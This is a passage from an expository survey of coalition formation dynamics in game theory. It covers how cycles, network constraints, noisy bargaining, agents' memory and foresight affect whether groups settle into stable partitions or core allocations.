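Without a common ranking, convergence depends on whether the agents' preferences contain a cycle, which Bonifacio and colleagues call a ring. A ring is a list of three or more teams, with the first following the last, in which each team overlaps with the next and all the agents they share prefer the next one. For example, the pairs {a,b}, {b,c} and {a,c} form a ring if b prefers {b,c} to {a,b}, c prefers {a,c} to {b,c}, and a prefers {a,b} to {a,c}. They prove that the process can return to a partition it has left if and only if there is a ring, so every sequence of moves ends when there is none. When there is a ring, the agents can form its teams in turn while everyone else is alone.

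A marriage market may contain rings, but some sequence of moves always leads out of them. The same is true when any two agents may pair up, as roommates do, provided that a stable matching exists and nobody is indifferent between two partners. But with larger teams, a game can have both a stable partition and a set of other partitions that the agents never leave once they enter it.

Bonifacio and colleagues give an example with nine researchers who apply for grants in teams. Researchers 3, 4 and 6 each claim 10 and the others each claim 50, but the grants are too small to meet all the claims. Each team divides its grant by the random arrival rule. Under this rule, members arrive one by one, and each takes as much of their claim as the remaining money allows. Each member's share is the average of what they would take across all possible orders of arrival.

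The partition {1,5}, {2,6}, {3,4}, {7,8}, {9} is stable. But if {1,2,3} and {4,5} form first, they never break up, because any group that could split them includes someone who would be worse off joining it. The other four researchers can then choose among only three teams.

| Team | Grant | Pay under random arrival | Pay in proportion to claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| {6,7,9} | 53 | 4.3, 24.3, 24.3 | 4.8, 24.1, 24.1 |
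| {6,8} | 9 | 4.5, 4.5 | 1.5, 7.5 |
| {7,8} | 34 | 17, 17 | 17, 17 |

Under random arrival, researcher 6 leaves 7 and 9 to join 8, for a gain of less than 0.2. Then 8 leaves 6 for 7, and 7 leaves 8 to re-form the first team with 6 and 9. No other group blocks at any step, so the four never settle.

If teams share their grants in proportion to claims, 6 would lose by joining 8, and {6,7,9} stays together. Gallo and Inarra had shown that a broad family of rules, which includes proportional sharing and awards as equal as the claims allow, never creates a ring. Bonifacio and colleagues conclude that agents can always reach a stable partition under these rules. They use a result of Pycia's to prove the same for rules that make any two agents agree on how to rank the teams they share. This agreement has to hold whatever the teams produce, because in the three-agent cycle with the trio ranked last,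 any two agents agree about the teams they share but the agents still cycle.

*Stable decompositions of coalition formation games* (Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme, 2020) turns this into a general test. A stable decomposition divides the agents into teams that stay together, circles of agents who keep moving through overlapping rings, and remaining agents with no lasting place in either. If a new group could break up one of the teams or circles, someone elsewhere in the decomposition refuses to join that group. Every game has at least one stable decomposition. When a game has a stable partition, the agents can reach one from every starting point if and only if no stable decomposition contains a circle.

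In the grant example, one decomposition consists of {1,2,3}, {4,5} and the four circling researchers. Bonifacio and colleagues suggest that an organiser who wants convergence should forbid some of the teams in the circle. For instance, {6,7,9} would last if the funder rejected joint applications from 6 and 8.

### When agents can team up only with people they know

In a large population, agents who would make a good team may never meet. Hoefer and colleagues place agents on a network of permanent acquaintances. Teammates also know one another, but only while their team exists. A group can form a team only if enough of its members already know each other. Every member receives the team's value, so the argument for a common ranking still applies and every sequence of moves ends. However, the final partition may be stable only because some agents have not met.

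Suppose a knows b, b knows c, and c knows d. The team {a,b,c} gives each member a payoff of 1, and {a,c,d} gives each member 2. If a team needs an organiser who knows everyone else in it, {a,c,d} cannot form at first, because c does not know a. But b can organise {a,b,c}, which introduces a to c, and c can then organise {a,c,d}. If instead all members of a team had to know one another beforehand, neither team could ever form.

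Hoefer and colleagues show that the time needed depends on which acquaintances a team requires.

| Who must already know whom | Moves needed to settle |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows everyone | at most n in the best order, and at most mn on average in a random order |
| One organiser knows everyone else | on the order of nm² in a well-chosen order |
| Any other fixed connected pattern | exponentially many in some games, whatever the order |

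If all members of a new team must already know each other, forming the team creates no new acquaintances, and breaking up existing teams may end some. The set of possible teams can therefore only shrink, and the most valuable group still never breaks up once it forms. With an organiser, agents can discover new teammates, but the organiser belongs to only one team at a time, so a new team can depend on temporary acquaintances from only one existing team.

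In other patterns, a team can depend on temporary acquaintances from two existing teams. The simplest is a chain of four agents, each of whom knows the next. Hoefer and colleagues connect a series of small groups so that each group has to receive the same introduction twice before it can make one for the next group. Acquaintances disappear when teams break up, so the earlier groups have to repeat their moves each time. With 20 such groups (244 agents and 141 possible teams), the first team has to form 1,048,576 times.

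The delay occurs because agents meet through their teams. If maintaining a team creates no links beyond those needed to form it, the bounds in the first row of the table apply to every pattern. If agents can also meet through a mutual acquaintance outside the new team, even teams of two or three can take exponentially long.

Agents who rank teams differently may have no route to stability. In *Locally Stable Marriage with Strict Preferences*, Hoefer and Wagner (2012) study marriage markets in which people find partners through a network. A stable matching always exists, but it is NP-hard to decide whether any sequence of moves leads to one, even if only one side of the market has a network. In ordinary marriage markets, where everyone can see everyone, agents can always reach some stable matching in a polynomial number of moves. But Hoefer, Vaz and Wagner prove in *Dynamics in Matching and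 Coalition Formation Games with Structural Constraints* that it is NP-hard to decide whether agents can reach a particular stable matching.

### Why rare mistakes do not break the tie

Occasional mistakes could free agents from a cycle, but they could also lead them out of a stable partition. Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, study the effect of such mistakes in games where each player chooses an action, such as which links to form in a network. In each period, a randomly selected group changes its members' actions if some change benefits them all. In a strong equilibrium, no group can make such a change. A closed cycle is a set of states in which improving moves can lead from any state to any other, but never out of the set. Every game has at least one strong equilibrium or closed cycle.

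In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If only single players can move, they end at mutual betrayal. If they can also move together, the game has only a closed cycle, in which both return to cooperation, then one betrays, then the other does.

Avrachenkov and Singh then allow mistakes: with a small probability proportional to ε, the selected group makes a change that does not benefit all its members. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive as ε goes to zero. They prove that every strong equilibrium and every closed cycle is stochastically stable. The selected group may be the set of all players, so a single mistaken joint move can lead from any state to any other. If there are J strong equilibria and closed cycles in total, it takes J − 1 mistakes to connect all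 the others to any one of them. This number is the same whichever one is chosen, so none of them is ruled out as ε goes to zero.

The same reasoning applies to the three agents who rank the trio between their two pairs. Suppose that in each period one of the three pairs or the trio is drawn at random, with equal probability. The drawn group forms if all its members gain, and otherwise forms by mistake with probability ε. Once the trio exists, any of the three pairs can break it up by mistake, so it ends with probability 3ε/4 per period. While the agents are changing partners, the trio forms by mistake with probability ε/4 per period. In the long run, they therefore spend a quarter of their time in the trio and three quarters changing partners. If mistakes become rarer, both phases last longer by the same factor, so these shares don't change.

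Letting players move together can change which equilibrium rare mistakes favour. In earlier models by Young and by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, players make mistakes separately, so moving from one equilibrium to another can take more mistakes than moving back. In coordination games, where two players do well only if they choose matching actions from two options, rare mistakes then favour the equilibrium that is less risky for each player. When the two can move together, they choose the equilibrium that gives both a higher payoff, if there is one, because they can switch to it without any mistake. If several strong equilibria remain, mistakes can favour some of them only if those are harder to leave by mistake than the others. This can happen when players make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, as in some models of bargaining over shares.

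## What happens when agents bargain over shares and sometimes make mistakes?

In most of the earlier models, an agent's team determined its payoff. When no rule fixes the shares, agents have to decide both who works with whom and how each team divides what it produces. Agents who react only to the present can reach the core, where no group could do better on its own, but they need some reason to try moves that bring no immediate gain.

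### Choosing a team and a demand

Dieckmann and Schwalbe (1998), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and the Core*, model agents who repeatedly choose a team and demand a share of its value. (Dieckmann later published as Arnold, so other authors cite the model as Arnold and Schwalbe's.)

1. The state is the current partition together with a demand d(i) from each agent i. Demands are multiples of a smallest unit of money.
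2. If the demands in a team S add up to no more than v(S), each member receives what it demands. Otherwise the negotiations fail, and each member falls back on v(i), the amount it could produce alone.
3. In each period, every agent has the same small chance of being able to revise its choice, independently of the others.
4. An agent who can revise assumes that nobody else will change anything. For each team it could be in, including a team of its own, it subtracts the other members' demands from what the team would produce with it.
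5. It picks the team with the largest remainder and demands all of it. It changes teams only if this is more than it receives now.

A newcomer takes only what the others have not claimed, so the receiving team has no reason to refuse the newcomer. The teammates left behind are not protected, because their old demands may now add up to more than they can produce. Dieckmann and Schwalbe therefore describe states in which nobody wants to revise as individually stable.

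Such a state exists whenever every team produces at least as much as its members would produce separately. The agents can all form one team and divide its value in any way that gives each at least its fallback payoff. There is then no other team to join, and nobody gains by going alone.

### Why best replies can get stuck

Many of these resting places are outside the core. In an example by Dieckmann and Schwalbe, each of three agents produces 2 alone, any pair produces 5, and all three together produce 8. Suppose all three work together and receive 4, 2 and 2. Agents 2 and 3 get 4 between them and could produce 5 as a pair, but they can't leave together. An agent who left alone would get 2, which is no more than it gets now, so nobody moves.

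The loss can be large. Suppose a lone agent produces nothing and a team of k agents produces k + 2. Ten agents produce 20 in five pairs but only 12 in a single team. Once they are in that team, agents who choose best replies stay there, however they divide the 12.

Dieckmann and Schwalbe therefore let agents experiment. If some group could produce more than its members now demand, each of those members occasionally picks a team and a demand at random. In the three-agent example, agents 2 and 3 experiment but agent 1 does not, because its demand of 4 is too high for any pair. One experiment is enough to reach the core.

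| Move | Partition | Demands | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | {1,2,3} | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 2 |
| Agent 2 experiments by going alone | {1,3}, {2} | 4, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 3 joins agent 2 | {2,3}, {1} | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Agent 1 joins them | {1,2,3} | 3, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |

After agent 2 leaves, agents 1 and 3 together demand 6 from a team that produces 5, so each falls back to a payoff of 2. Agent 3 can then get 3 by joining agent 2, and agent 1 can get 3 by joining the two of them. Every pair now receives at least 5, so no agent has a reason to experiment again. Agent 2, which moved first, ends up with the same payoff it had at the start.

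When agents experiment, the core allocations are the only permanent ones, and if the core is non-empty, the agents reach one with probability one from any starting point. To prove this, Dieckmann and Schwalbe describe a path that is possible from every state. First, all the agents who have a reason to experiment go alone and demand only their fallback payoffs. Any larger teams still together fit into some core allocation, and the agents who are alone then all switch to their places in it at once. This path always has some chance of occurring, so the agents eventually follow it unless they reach the core another way first.

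The proof gives no useful estimate of the time needed. Suppose ten agents are alone, each has 100 possible demands, and in any period an agent has a 10% chance to revise and then a 1% chance to experiment. An agent can choose among ten teams and 100 demands, so the chance that it makes one particular switch in a given period is one in a million. The chance that all ten make the right switches in the same period is one in 10^60. Agents may have much quicker routes, as in the table.

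The result also depends on the assumption that agents stop experimenting as soon as they reach the core, which makes core allocations permanent by construction. The theorem shows that the agents reach the core instead of cycling. To know when to experiment, they must know what every group could produce, and they must accept a possible loss now for a gain two periods ahead. Dieckmann and Schwalbe extend the result to teams whose value depends on how the other agents are grouped, as with cartels in the same industry.

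### Errors that depend on what they cost

The core often contains many allocations. In the three-agent example, payoffs of (3, 2, 3) and (3, 3, 2) are equally permanent, so which one the agents end up with depends on history. If agents sometimes make mistakes even inside the core, they will move from one core allocation to another and may spend more time at some than at others. In Avrachenkov and Singh's model, where all joint mistakes are about equally rare, adding mistakes did not rule out any strong equilibrium. *Stochastic stability under logit choice in coalitional bargaining problems* (Sawa, 2018) instead assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose an agent more payoff, as they are in several laboratory experiments.

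In each period of Sawa's process, chance picks a group and a proposal for dividing what that group can produce. Each member compares its proposed share with its current one and accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gain/η)),

where the gain is the change in its utility and η is the level of noise. This is the logit choice rule. An indifferent agent accepts half the time, and as η falls towards zero, agents almost always accept gains and refuse losses. If every member accepts, the group forms. Any team that loses a member dissolves, and its remaining members are left alone. If the group is already a team, it just divides its value differently.

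All agents have the same utility function u, and an extra unit of money adds less utility for a richer agent, so the richest agent loses the least utility by mistakenly giving up one unit. When the noise η is low, the chance that an agent accepts a loss is roughly e^(−loss/η), so even a small difference in the loss can change this chance by a large factor.

Three agents have v({1,2,3}) = 12 and v({1,2}) = 9, and every other team has a value of 0. Agent 3 can get at most 3 in the core, because agents 1 and 2 could earn 9 without it. If utility is the square root of money and the agents now receive 6, 4 and 2, giving up the smallest unit, 0.1, would lower their utilities by about 0.020, 0.025 and 0.036 respectively. Richer agents lose less utility from such a mistake, so mistaken transfers from rich to poor are more common than transfers in the other direction, and the shares drift towards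 equality.

The drift stops when agents 1 and 2 have little more than 9 between them. With exactly 9, they would be indifferent between staying and leaving as a pair. Since an agent accepts half the time when an offer would leave its share unchanged, the team of three would soon break up. Sawa therefore uses the strict core, in which any other group receives at least one unit more than it could produce. The stochastically stable allocations, which keep positive long-run probability as noise vanishes, are the ones in the strict core whose largest share is as small as possible.

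In the example, agents 1 and 2 must receive at least 9.1 together, so one of them gets at least 4.6. Three allocations keep the largest share at 4.6: (4.6, 4.5, 2.9), (4.5, 4.6, 2.9) and (4.6, 4.6, 2.8). As the unit of money shrinks, they all approach (4.5, 4.5, 3). An equal split would lower the largest share to 4, but agents 1 and 2 would leave it. When the equal split is in the strict core, it is the only stochastically stable allocation.

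Sawa applies the result to four consumers who share a water system. Serving one, two, three or four of them costs 40, 60, 70 or 80, and they value the service at 41, 24, 22 and 13, so serving all four leaves a surplus of 20. The strict core allows divisions as different as (17, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 8, 8, 2). The first three consumers could keep a surplus of 17 without the fourth, so when shares are in units of 1, the strict core must give them at least 18 in total. The only stochastically stable division is (6, 6, 6, 2), in which the consumers pay 35, 18, 16 and 11.

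### How far the push towards equality goes

The criterion limits the largest share but may not determine the others when the best partition has several teams. In another of Sawa's examples, one pair produces 4, another produces 10, and all four agents together produce only 12. In the long run, both pairs split their value equally. Adding a fifth agent changes the outcome for the first pair. This agent produces 4 alone and would raise the pair's output from 4 to 7 by joining. It sometimes joins by mistake for a share of 3 and then leaves. This breaks up the pair, whose members then have to agree on a new division and may split their 4 as (1, 3), (2, 2) or (3, 1). The second pair still splits its 10 equally.

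Equality also depends on the agents valuing money in the same way. Suppose three agents produce 12 together and nothing in smaller groups, and agent i's utility from an amount x is √(i × x), so agent 3 is the most sensitive to money. The process then favours the allocation that maximises the smallest utility loss any agent would suffer from giving up one unit. With a unit of 1, this allocation is (2, 4, 6). If the agents had the same utility function, each would get 4. (Sawa prints agent 3's share as 7, but the shares must add up to 12.) With at most three agents, an allocation that maximises total utility within the strict core always meets this criterion.

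### The same criterion with a different kind of error

Agents can also favour divisions in which the largest share is small when all mistakes are equally rare. In Agastya's *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (1994), each player announces a demand without saying which team it is for. Teams form among players whose demands can be met together, and larger teams take precedence if they can meet every member's demand. Each player looks at a random sample of recent demands and chooses the demand that would have earned the most on average against them.

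Suppose a player who usually receives x sees that others demanded one unit δ too much in a fraction p of its sample. If it keeps demanding x, it expects to receive it with probability 1 − p. If it demands x − δ, it can expect to receive that every time. It gives way when

p ≥ 1 − u(x − δ)/u(x).

If utility is proportional to money, the right-hand side is δ/x. With a unit of 0.1 and a sample of 300 periods, a player with 6 gives way after 5 mistakes, one with 4.5 after 7, and one with 3 after 10. The richest player again gives way first, so (4.5, 4.5, 3) is the hardest allocation to disturb in the example.

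The published version, *Perturbed adaptive dynamics in coalition form games* (Agastya, 1999), notes that the selected allocation may not be unique, however small the unit is. The working paper gives an example in which two players can produce 100 and four can produce 101. The first two receive 50 each, and the other two may divide the remaining 1 in any way that gives each at least one unit.

In a two-player bargain where the players value money differently, Sawa's and Agastya's processes lead to different outcomes. Sawa's agents react to the absolute loss in utility from giving up one unit of money, u(x) − u(x − δ), and end up at the split that maximises the sum of their utilities. Agastya's players react to the proportional loss and, as the unit of money shrinks, end up at the split that maximises the product. If utility were proportional to money, every agent in Sawa's model would lose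 the same amount by giving up a unit, and the model would no longer favour equal shares.

Agastya's result also depends on what teams produce. The players reach the core if a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger team as to a smaller one, and if each player samples a small enough part of the remembered past. With three players, a third of the remembered past is small enough.

Without the condition on output, the agents may settle outside the core. Suppose a buyer can produce 300 with either of two sellers, and all three together can produce 302. Neither seller gets more than 2 in the core, because the buyer and the other seller can produce 300 without it. But all three players can keep demanding 150 indefinitely. Each seller then trades half the time and expects 75, and could be sure of a trade only by demanding 2. Asking for slightly less than 150 would not make a seller more likely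 to trade, because either pair's demands would still total no more than 300 and the pair would still be chosen at random.

Players who can make joint agreements avoid this trap, because the buyer and one seller can agree on a deal that is better for both. In Sawa's process with a unit of 1, the buyer gets 300 and each seller gets 1. Errors still favour allocations whose largest share is as small as possible, but this very unequal allocation is the only one in the strict core.

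### Why joint decisions can favour the poorest

*Recontracting and stochastic stability in cooperative games* (Newton, 2012) combines joint decisions with memory and equally rare errors. When players make no errors, they reach the core, and this result does not require Agastya's condition on output. For a common class of utility functions, including the square root, errors then favour the core allocations that give the poorest player as much as possible.

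A simplified calculation shows why joint decisions make this difference. Suppose utility is proportional to money, and agent 3 in the example sometimes demands an extra 0.1. Agents 1 and 2, who have 9 between them, can accept this demand together and split the loss in proportion to their shares. Each then gives up a fraction 0.1/9 of its share, so both agree once mistakes make up about 1.1% of the sample. If the allocation were (5, 5, 2), they would have 10 between them and would agree once mistakes made up 1% of the sample.

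The threshold is therefore lowest when the player who makes the mistakes is the poorest, because the others then have the most to share the loss with. Raising the poorest player's payoff makes an allocation harder to disturb. Agent 3 cannot get more than 3 in the core, so it gets exactly 3. Agents 1 and 2 can divide the remaining 9 in any way that gives each at least 3, so (6, 3, 3) and (4.5, 4.5, 3) are equally good under the criterion.

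| Model | Who decides | What they respond to | Errors | Long-run allocation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agastya | single players | a sample of past demands | all equally rare | (4.5, 4.5, 3) |
| Newton | groups | a sample of past demands | all equally rare | 3 for agent 3, at least 3 for each of the others |
| Sawa | groups | the present state | rarer if they cost more | close to (4.5, 4.5, 3) |

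Agastya's and Newton's models differ mainly in who decides. Players in both respond to a sample, so the number of mistakes needed to change a demand varies between allocations. Sawa's agents respond only to the present, so a single mistake can move them to another core allocation. If all mistakes were equally rare, there would be no reason to expect one core allocation over another. Which one to expect therefore depends on how much agents lose by the mistake.

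These agents favour more equal allocations because of how they make and respond to mistakes, not because they are trying to be fair. Changing how they make or respond to mistakes can change which allocation they favour.

### Agents who know less

Agents can reach the core with less information than these models assume. *Uncoupled Aspiration Adaptation Dynamics Into the Core* (Nax, 2019) studies agents who observe their own payoffs and the past actions of others, but not the others' payoffs. Each agent has an aspiration, the payoff it currently demands, which it may lower when the demand is not met and raise when more seems possible. If the core is non-empty, the agents reach it in finite time with probability one and then stay there.

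Bargaining based on aspirations can also lead to nearly equal shares. In *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange* (Nax, 2015), agents divide a single pie and react only to their own past payoffs. Every division occurs occasionally, but most of the time they split the pie almost equally.

The thesis *Equity and power in a cooperative trial-and-error game* studies a variant of Nax's work in which the rule itself pushes shares towards equality. Whenever the demands add up to exactly the available surplus, a randomly chosen agent raises its demand by a small step. If the demands are then too high, one agent outside any group whose demands can still be met has to lower its demand, and it is chosen with probability proportional to the size of that demand. Suppose four agents can produce something only together, and one of them demands 40% of the total. That agent is chosen to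 raise its demand 25% of the time and to lower it about 40% of the time, so its share tends to fall.

### When the core is empty

The core is empty for the three workers of whom any two can earn 90 euros, and Dieckmann and Schwalbe show how best replies can then cycle. Worker 1 is with worker 2 and demands all 90, while worker 3 is alone and demands nothing. Worker 2 leaves to join worker 3 and demands 90. Worker 1 is now alone and has to reduce its demand to 0. Worker 3 then leaves worker 2 to join worker 1 and demands 90, so worker 2 has to reduce its demand to 0. The cycle continues because the partner who receives nothing can always join the worker left alone, who will accept nothing.

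With best replies alone, the three workers could also stay together under any division of the 90. When agents also experiment, none of these divisions is permanent, because some pair always receives less than 90. The agents then have no permanent state. In Nax's aspiration process, agents also never settle when the core is empty, and they pass through every possible team repeatedly.

Some predictions remain possible. *The Equivalence of the Minimal Dominant Set and the Myopic Stable Set* (Herings and Kóczy, 2020) compares two generalisations of the core that are never empty. Roughly, each is a smallest set of outcomes that successive breakaways can lead into but not out of. Such a set may contain many outcomes, so it may only narrow down which ones the agents will keep moving between.

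Sawa identifies teams that settle even though the core is empty. A team is unbeatable if its members can divide its value so that nobody could lure any of them away, even with an offer that only matched their current share. Suppose two more workers join the three above and can produce 10 together but nothing in any other team. The original three still have no stable arrangement. As errors become rare, the new pair is almost always together, and neither member gets more than 5.

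### How long the long run is

Errors strongly favour some core allocations over others only when errors are rare, but agents then move slowly between allocations. In the earlier example with a unit of 0.1 and square-root utility, when η = 0.01, an agent who has 6 accepts the loss of one unit about 11% of the time, and an agent who has 4.6 does so about 9% of the time. At these rates the agents move quickly, but the difference between the rates is small.

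With η = 0.001, the agent with 4.6 is about 19 times less likely to accept the loss than the agent with 6. But even the agent with 6 accepts it only about once in 800 million proposals. If it received one such proposal every second, it would take about 25 years on average to give up the first 0.1. It would need 14 such losses to get from 6 to 4.6, and each would take longer than the one before. An agent with 4.6 would take about 480 years on average to give up another 0.1.

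In the meantime, the agents stay close to the core allocation they reached first. Over any realistic period, the outcome can therefore depend more on their starting point and the order of early proposals than on which allocation errors make most likely in the limit.

The delay depends on the process. In an earlier draft, *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Newton describes long expected waits as a known problem with this method and argues that joint decisions can shorten them, because agents who decide together can make a change that would otherwise require several separate mistakes. In Nax's process for dividing a single pie, the expected wait for an almost equal split grows only quadratically.

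## What changes when agents remember the past or look ahead?

In most of the models so far, agents value a partner as highly as before, however often that partner has left them. History affected agents' choices only through pay, as under seniority rules, or through players' samples of past demands. Boehmer and colleagues instead let each move change how much other agents value the agent who made it.

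### Resentment and appreciation

Each agent starts with a numerical value for every other agent. Resentful agents lower their value for a teammate by 1 when that teammate leaves, and appreciative agents raise their value for a newcomer by 1 when the newcomer joins their team. The mover's own values stay the same, and neither resentment nor gratitude fades with time.

Suppose Alice wants to be alone and Bob wants to be with Alice, so he keeps joining her and she keeps leaving. He values her at 3 and she values him at −3. If Bob is resentful, her third departure brings the value he places on her down to 0, and he stops following her. If Alice is appreciative, his third arrival brings the value she places on him up to 0, and she stays. However, the changes must not shrink over time. If Bob lowered his value for Alice by 1, then by 1/2, then by 1/4 and so on, it would stay above 1, and he would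 follow her forever.

Boehmer and colleagues study games in which an agent's utility is either the sum or the average of its values for its teammates. A move is individually rational if it leaves the mover at least as well off as it would be alone. In both kinds of game, every sequence of moves ends if resentful agents make only individually rational moves, whether they move one at a time or in groups. For single agents who need nobody's consent, the proof is by contradiction.

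1. There are finitely many possible moves, so from some point on, every move that still happens must happen infinitely often.
2. Suppose that after this point i joins a team containing j, and j later leaves i. Then j leaves i again and again. Agent i's value for j keeps falling and none of its other values ever rises, so eventually i would rather be alone than in any team with j. But then i cannot repeat its move, which contradicts step 1. Hence nobody leaves an agent who has joined them.
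3. When i moves again, everyone it joined is therefore still there. Nobody can have arrived in the meantime either, because i would now be leaving someone who had joined it. So i leaves exactly the team it joined, which it values as much as it did then.
4. Agent i's utility therefore rises from each of its moves to the next. It has finitely many teams to choose from, so it must stop.

Without individual rationality, an agent may leave a very bad team for a less bad one, even though it would do better alone. Boehmer and colleagues give an example in which six agents with average utilities can do this forever. In each round of 18 moves, every agent leaves every other agent exactly once, so each agent's value for every other agent falls by 1. The average for every team of two or more also falls by 1. The values keep falling without limit, but the agents still rank these teams in the same order,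 so the moves can repeat.

Appreciation can also leave rankings unchanged. Suppose a values b at 4 and c at 1, b values c at 4 and a at 1, and c values a at 4 and b at 1. An agent's utility is the average of its values for its team's members, and a group can form a team if all its members gain. The three agents can keep changing partners. If a and b start together, b leaves a for c, then c leaves b for a, and then a leaves c for b. Each pair forms once in every round of three moves, so each round of appreciation raises every value equally, and each agent still values its favourite 3 more than the other agent.

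Resentment wears away an agent's preference for one partner over the other, because the agent left behind is always the one who likes the leaver best. If a and b pair up first, the three agents stop switching partners after eight more moves, when a no longer values b above c.

The table gives the results for both classes. "Ends" means that every sequence of moves ends.

| Utility | Agents | Groups move | New team can refuse | Old team can refuse | Nobody can refuse |
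|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | resentful | ends | ends | open | open |
| Sum | resentful, individually rational | ends | ends | ends | ends |
| Sum | appreciative | may cycle | open | ends | open |
| Average | resentful | open | open | open | may cycle |
| Average | resentful, individually rational | ends | ends | ends | ends |
| Average | appreciative | may cycle | open | open | may cycle |

Appreciative agents with summed utilities eventually stop changing teams if old teammates can block a departure. This is because two agents who keep joining each other come to like each other, and each then blocks the other from leaving. Boehmer and colleagues prove that a repeating cycle exists either in all four of the open cases for summed utilities or in none of them. Part of the proof reverses a cycle, so that every departure becomes an arrival and resentment becomes appreciation.

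It also matters who feels the resentment. If movers resent the people they leave, Alice thinks less of Bob each time she leaves him, but Bob has no reason to stop following her.

### Do the agents still want what they wanted?

Boehmer and colleagues simulated games with 50 agents. When nobody could veto a move, almost none of the games settled if the agents had no memory, but all of them did once the agents had memory, both when the agents' values for one another were unrelated and when the agents largely agreed on who is a good teammate. These values lie roughly between −100 and 100. The table gives averages over 100 games of each kind.

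| Values | Memory | Moves | Teams | Size of largest team | Agents who would move under their original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | resentful | 60,055 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Unrelated | appreciative | 4,309 | 2.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 |
| Unrelated | both | 15,261 | 5.3 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| Largely agreed | resentful | 968 | 25.7 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
| Largely agreed | appreciative | 1,226 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
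| Largely agreed | both | 694 | 24.6 | 25.3 | 4.7 |

Resentful agents with unrelated values stop moving because they no longer like anybody. They make about 1,200 moves each, their values fall by 51 on average, and all end up alone. Under their original values, all 50 would want to move. Appreciative agents mostly end up in one large team, but about 19 of the 50 would have preferred to be alone under their original values. In both cases, memory produces stability by changing the agents' values, which makes the game easier than the original.

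When agents largely agree, the outcome stays closer to what they first wanted. About half of them, usually the more popular ones, form one large team, and the rest are alone or in pairs. Only about one agent in ten would want to move if it still had its original values. This depends on how strongly the agents agree. When individual opinions varied ten times as much, 75 of 100 games with resentful agents had not settled after 100,000 moves.

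Of the games with 25 agents, 13 settled even without memory. In those games, resentful agents always reached a partition that was also stable under the original values, but appreciative agents sometimes did not.

If people do grow tired of partners who leave them, and their present feelings determine whether they move, the model gives a reason why real groups do not chase one another forever. It gives much less reason to think that a lasting team suits its members. An outside observer who saw 50 people living alone could not tell whether they had always preferred to live alone or had stopped liking one another over time.

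Agents can also reach stable teams without remembering the past if they care about their friends. In *Loyalty in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kober (2021) define a loyal agent's utility as the lowest among its own original utility and those of the teammates it likes. In the earlier example of three agents who kept changing partners, a had a utility of 4 in the pair {a,b} and b had 1, so loyalty lowers a's utility to 1. Every pair now gives both members 1, while the team of three gives each agent 2.5, so they form the team of three and never leave it.

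Applying the same rule to the new utilities makes agents also care about friends of friends. After at most n repetitions, each agent counts the utility of the worst-off teammate it is connected to by a chain of friendships. Bullinger and Kober show that if liking is mutual, this final game has a Pareto-optimal partition in the core, under a mild condition that both sums and averages meet.

Loyal agents are not purely self-interested, and their best team is harder to find. When every other agent is either a friend or an enemy, a selfish agent's best team contains all its friends and no enemies, but finding a loyal agent's best team is NP-hard even if all friendships are mutual.

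### What foresight can prevent and what it can start

Agents with foresight keep their preferences but judge a move by what will follow it. Foresight would not help Alice and Bob, because Bob gains from every period he spends with Alice and would keep joining her even if he knew that she was about to leave.

In the process that Konishi and Ray proposed in 2003, agents value a state by the whole stream of payoffs they expect from it. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, builds on this process and defines agent i's value for state x by

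value(i, x) = (1 − δ) × pay(i, x) + δ × [sum over states y of p(x → y) × value(i, y)].

Here p(x → y) is the probability that the agents move from x to y in the next period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. Multiplying pay by 1 − δ keeps values on the same scale as pay, so receiving 4 forever has a value of 4. Agents agree to a move only if they expect it to raise their value, and their beliefs about p must match what they all do. When δ is close to 0, they behave much like myopic agents.

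Heitzig gives an example with three identical players, who could be countries coordinating their emissions cuts. Those who sign an agreement split their gain equally, relative to the situation just before they signed.

| Agreements | Pay of A | Pay of B | Pay of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| all three at once | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| A and B first, then C joins them | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

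While C stays out, it benefits from the others' cuts without making the same effort, so it starts from a better position when it joins.

Suppose A and B invite C to sign a three-way agreement. A myopic C accepts, because its payoff rises immediately from 2.5 to 4.5. But C may expect that if it refuses, A and B will sign without it next period and admit it the period after. C would then get 2.5 this period, 4.5 the next and 5.5 in every later period. This stream has a value of 2.5 + 2δ + δ², which exceeds 4.5 if δ is above about 0.73. A patient C therefore turns down the immediate gain. A and B may reason the same way, in which case all three stay at 2.5 while each waits for the other two to sign.

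Foresight can also justify a move that lowers an agent's immediate payoff. Suppose two workers each earn 1 per period on private projects. A common project pays nothing to one worker alone but 3 each to two. A myopic worker never starts it. A worker who expects the other to join in the next period expects nothing in the first period and 3 in every later one. The discounted average payoff is 3δ per period, compared with 1 from the private project, so the worker starts the common project if δ is above 1/3.

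An agent with limited foresight might count only its payoffs over the next k periods. The worker would start the common project with k = 2, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1. Country C would wait to sign only if it had a longer horizon. Over four periods, signing and waiting both yield 18, but over five, waiting yields 23.5 and signing yields 22.5. Agents who look two or three periods ahead would therefore start the project and sign the agreement at once, so in these two examples the group does better when agents have a little foresight than when they have none or a lot.

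### Agreements inside agreements

In Heitzig's full model, groups that have already signed an agreement can jointly sign a larger one. For example, two linked carbon markets can merge into a wider market while both remain in force inside it. Everyone covered by a new agreement must consent to it. Ending an agreement also ends every larger one that contains it, because one of the larger agreement's parties no longer exists.

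Heitzig considers two rules for ending an agreement. Under unanimous exit, everyone in the outermost agreement that would end must consent. Under unilateral exit, any member of an agreement can end it. Unilateral exit is more realistic for countries, since most treaties, including the Paris Agreement, let any party withdraw.

The agents bargain as follows in each period.

1. A randomly chosen player proposes to sign an agreement, end one or change nothing.
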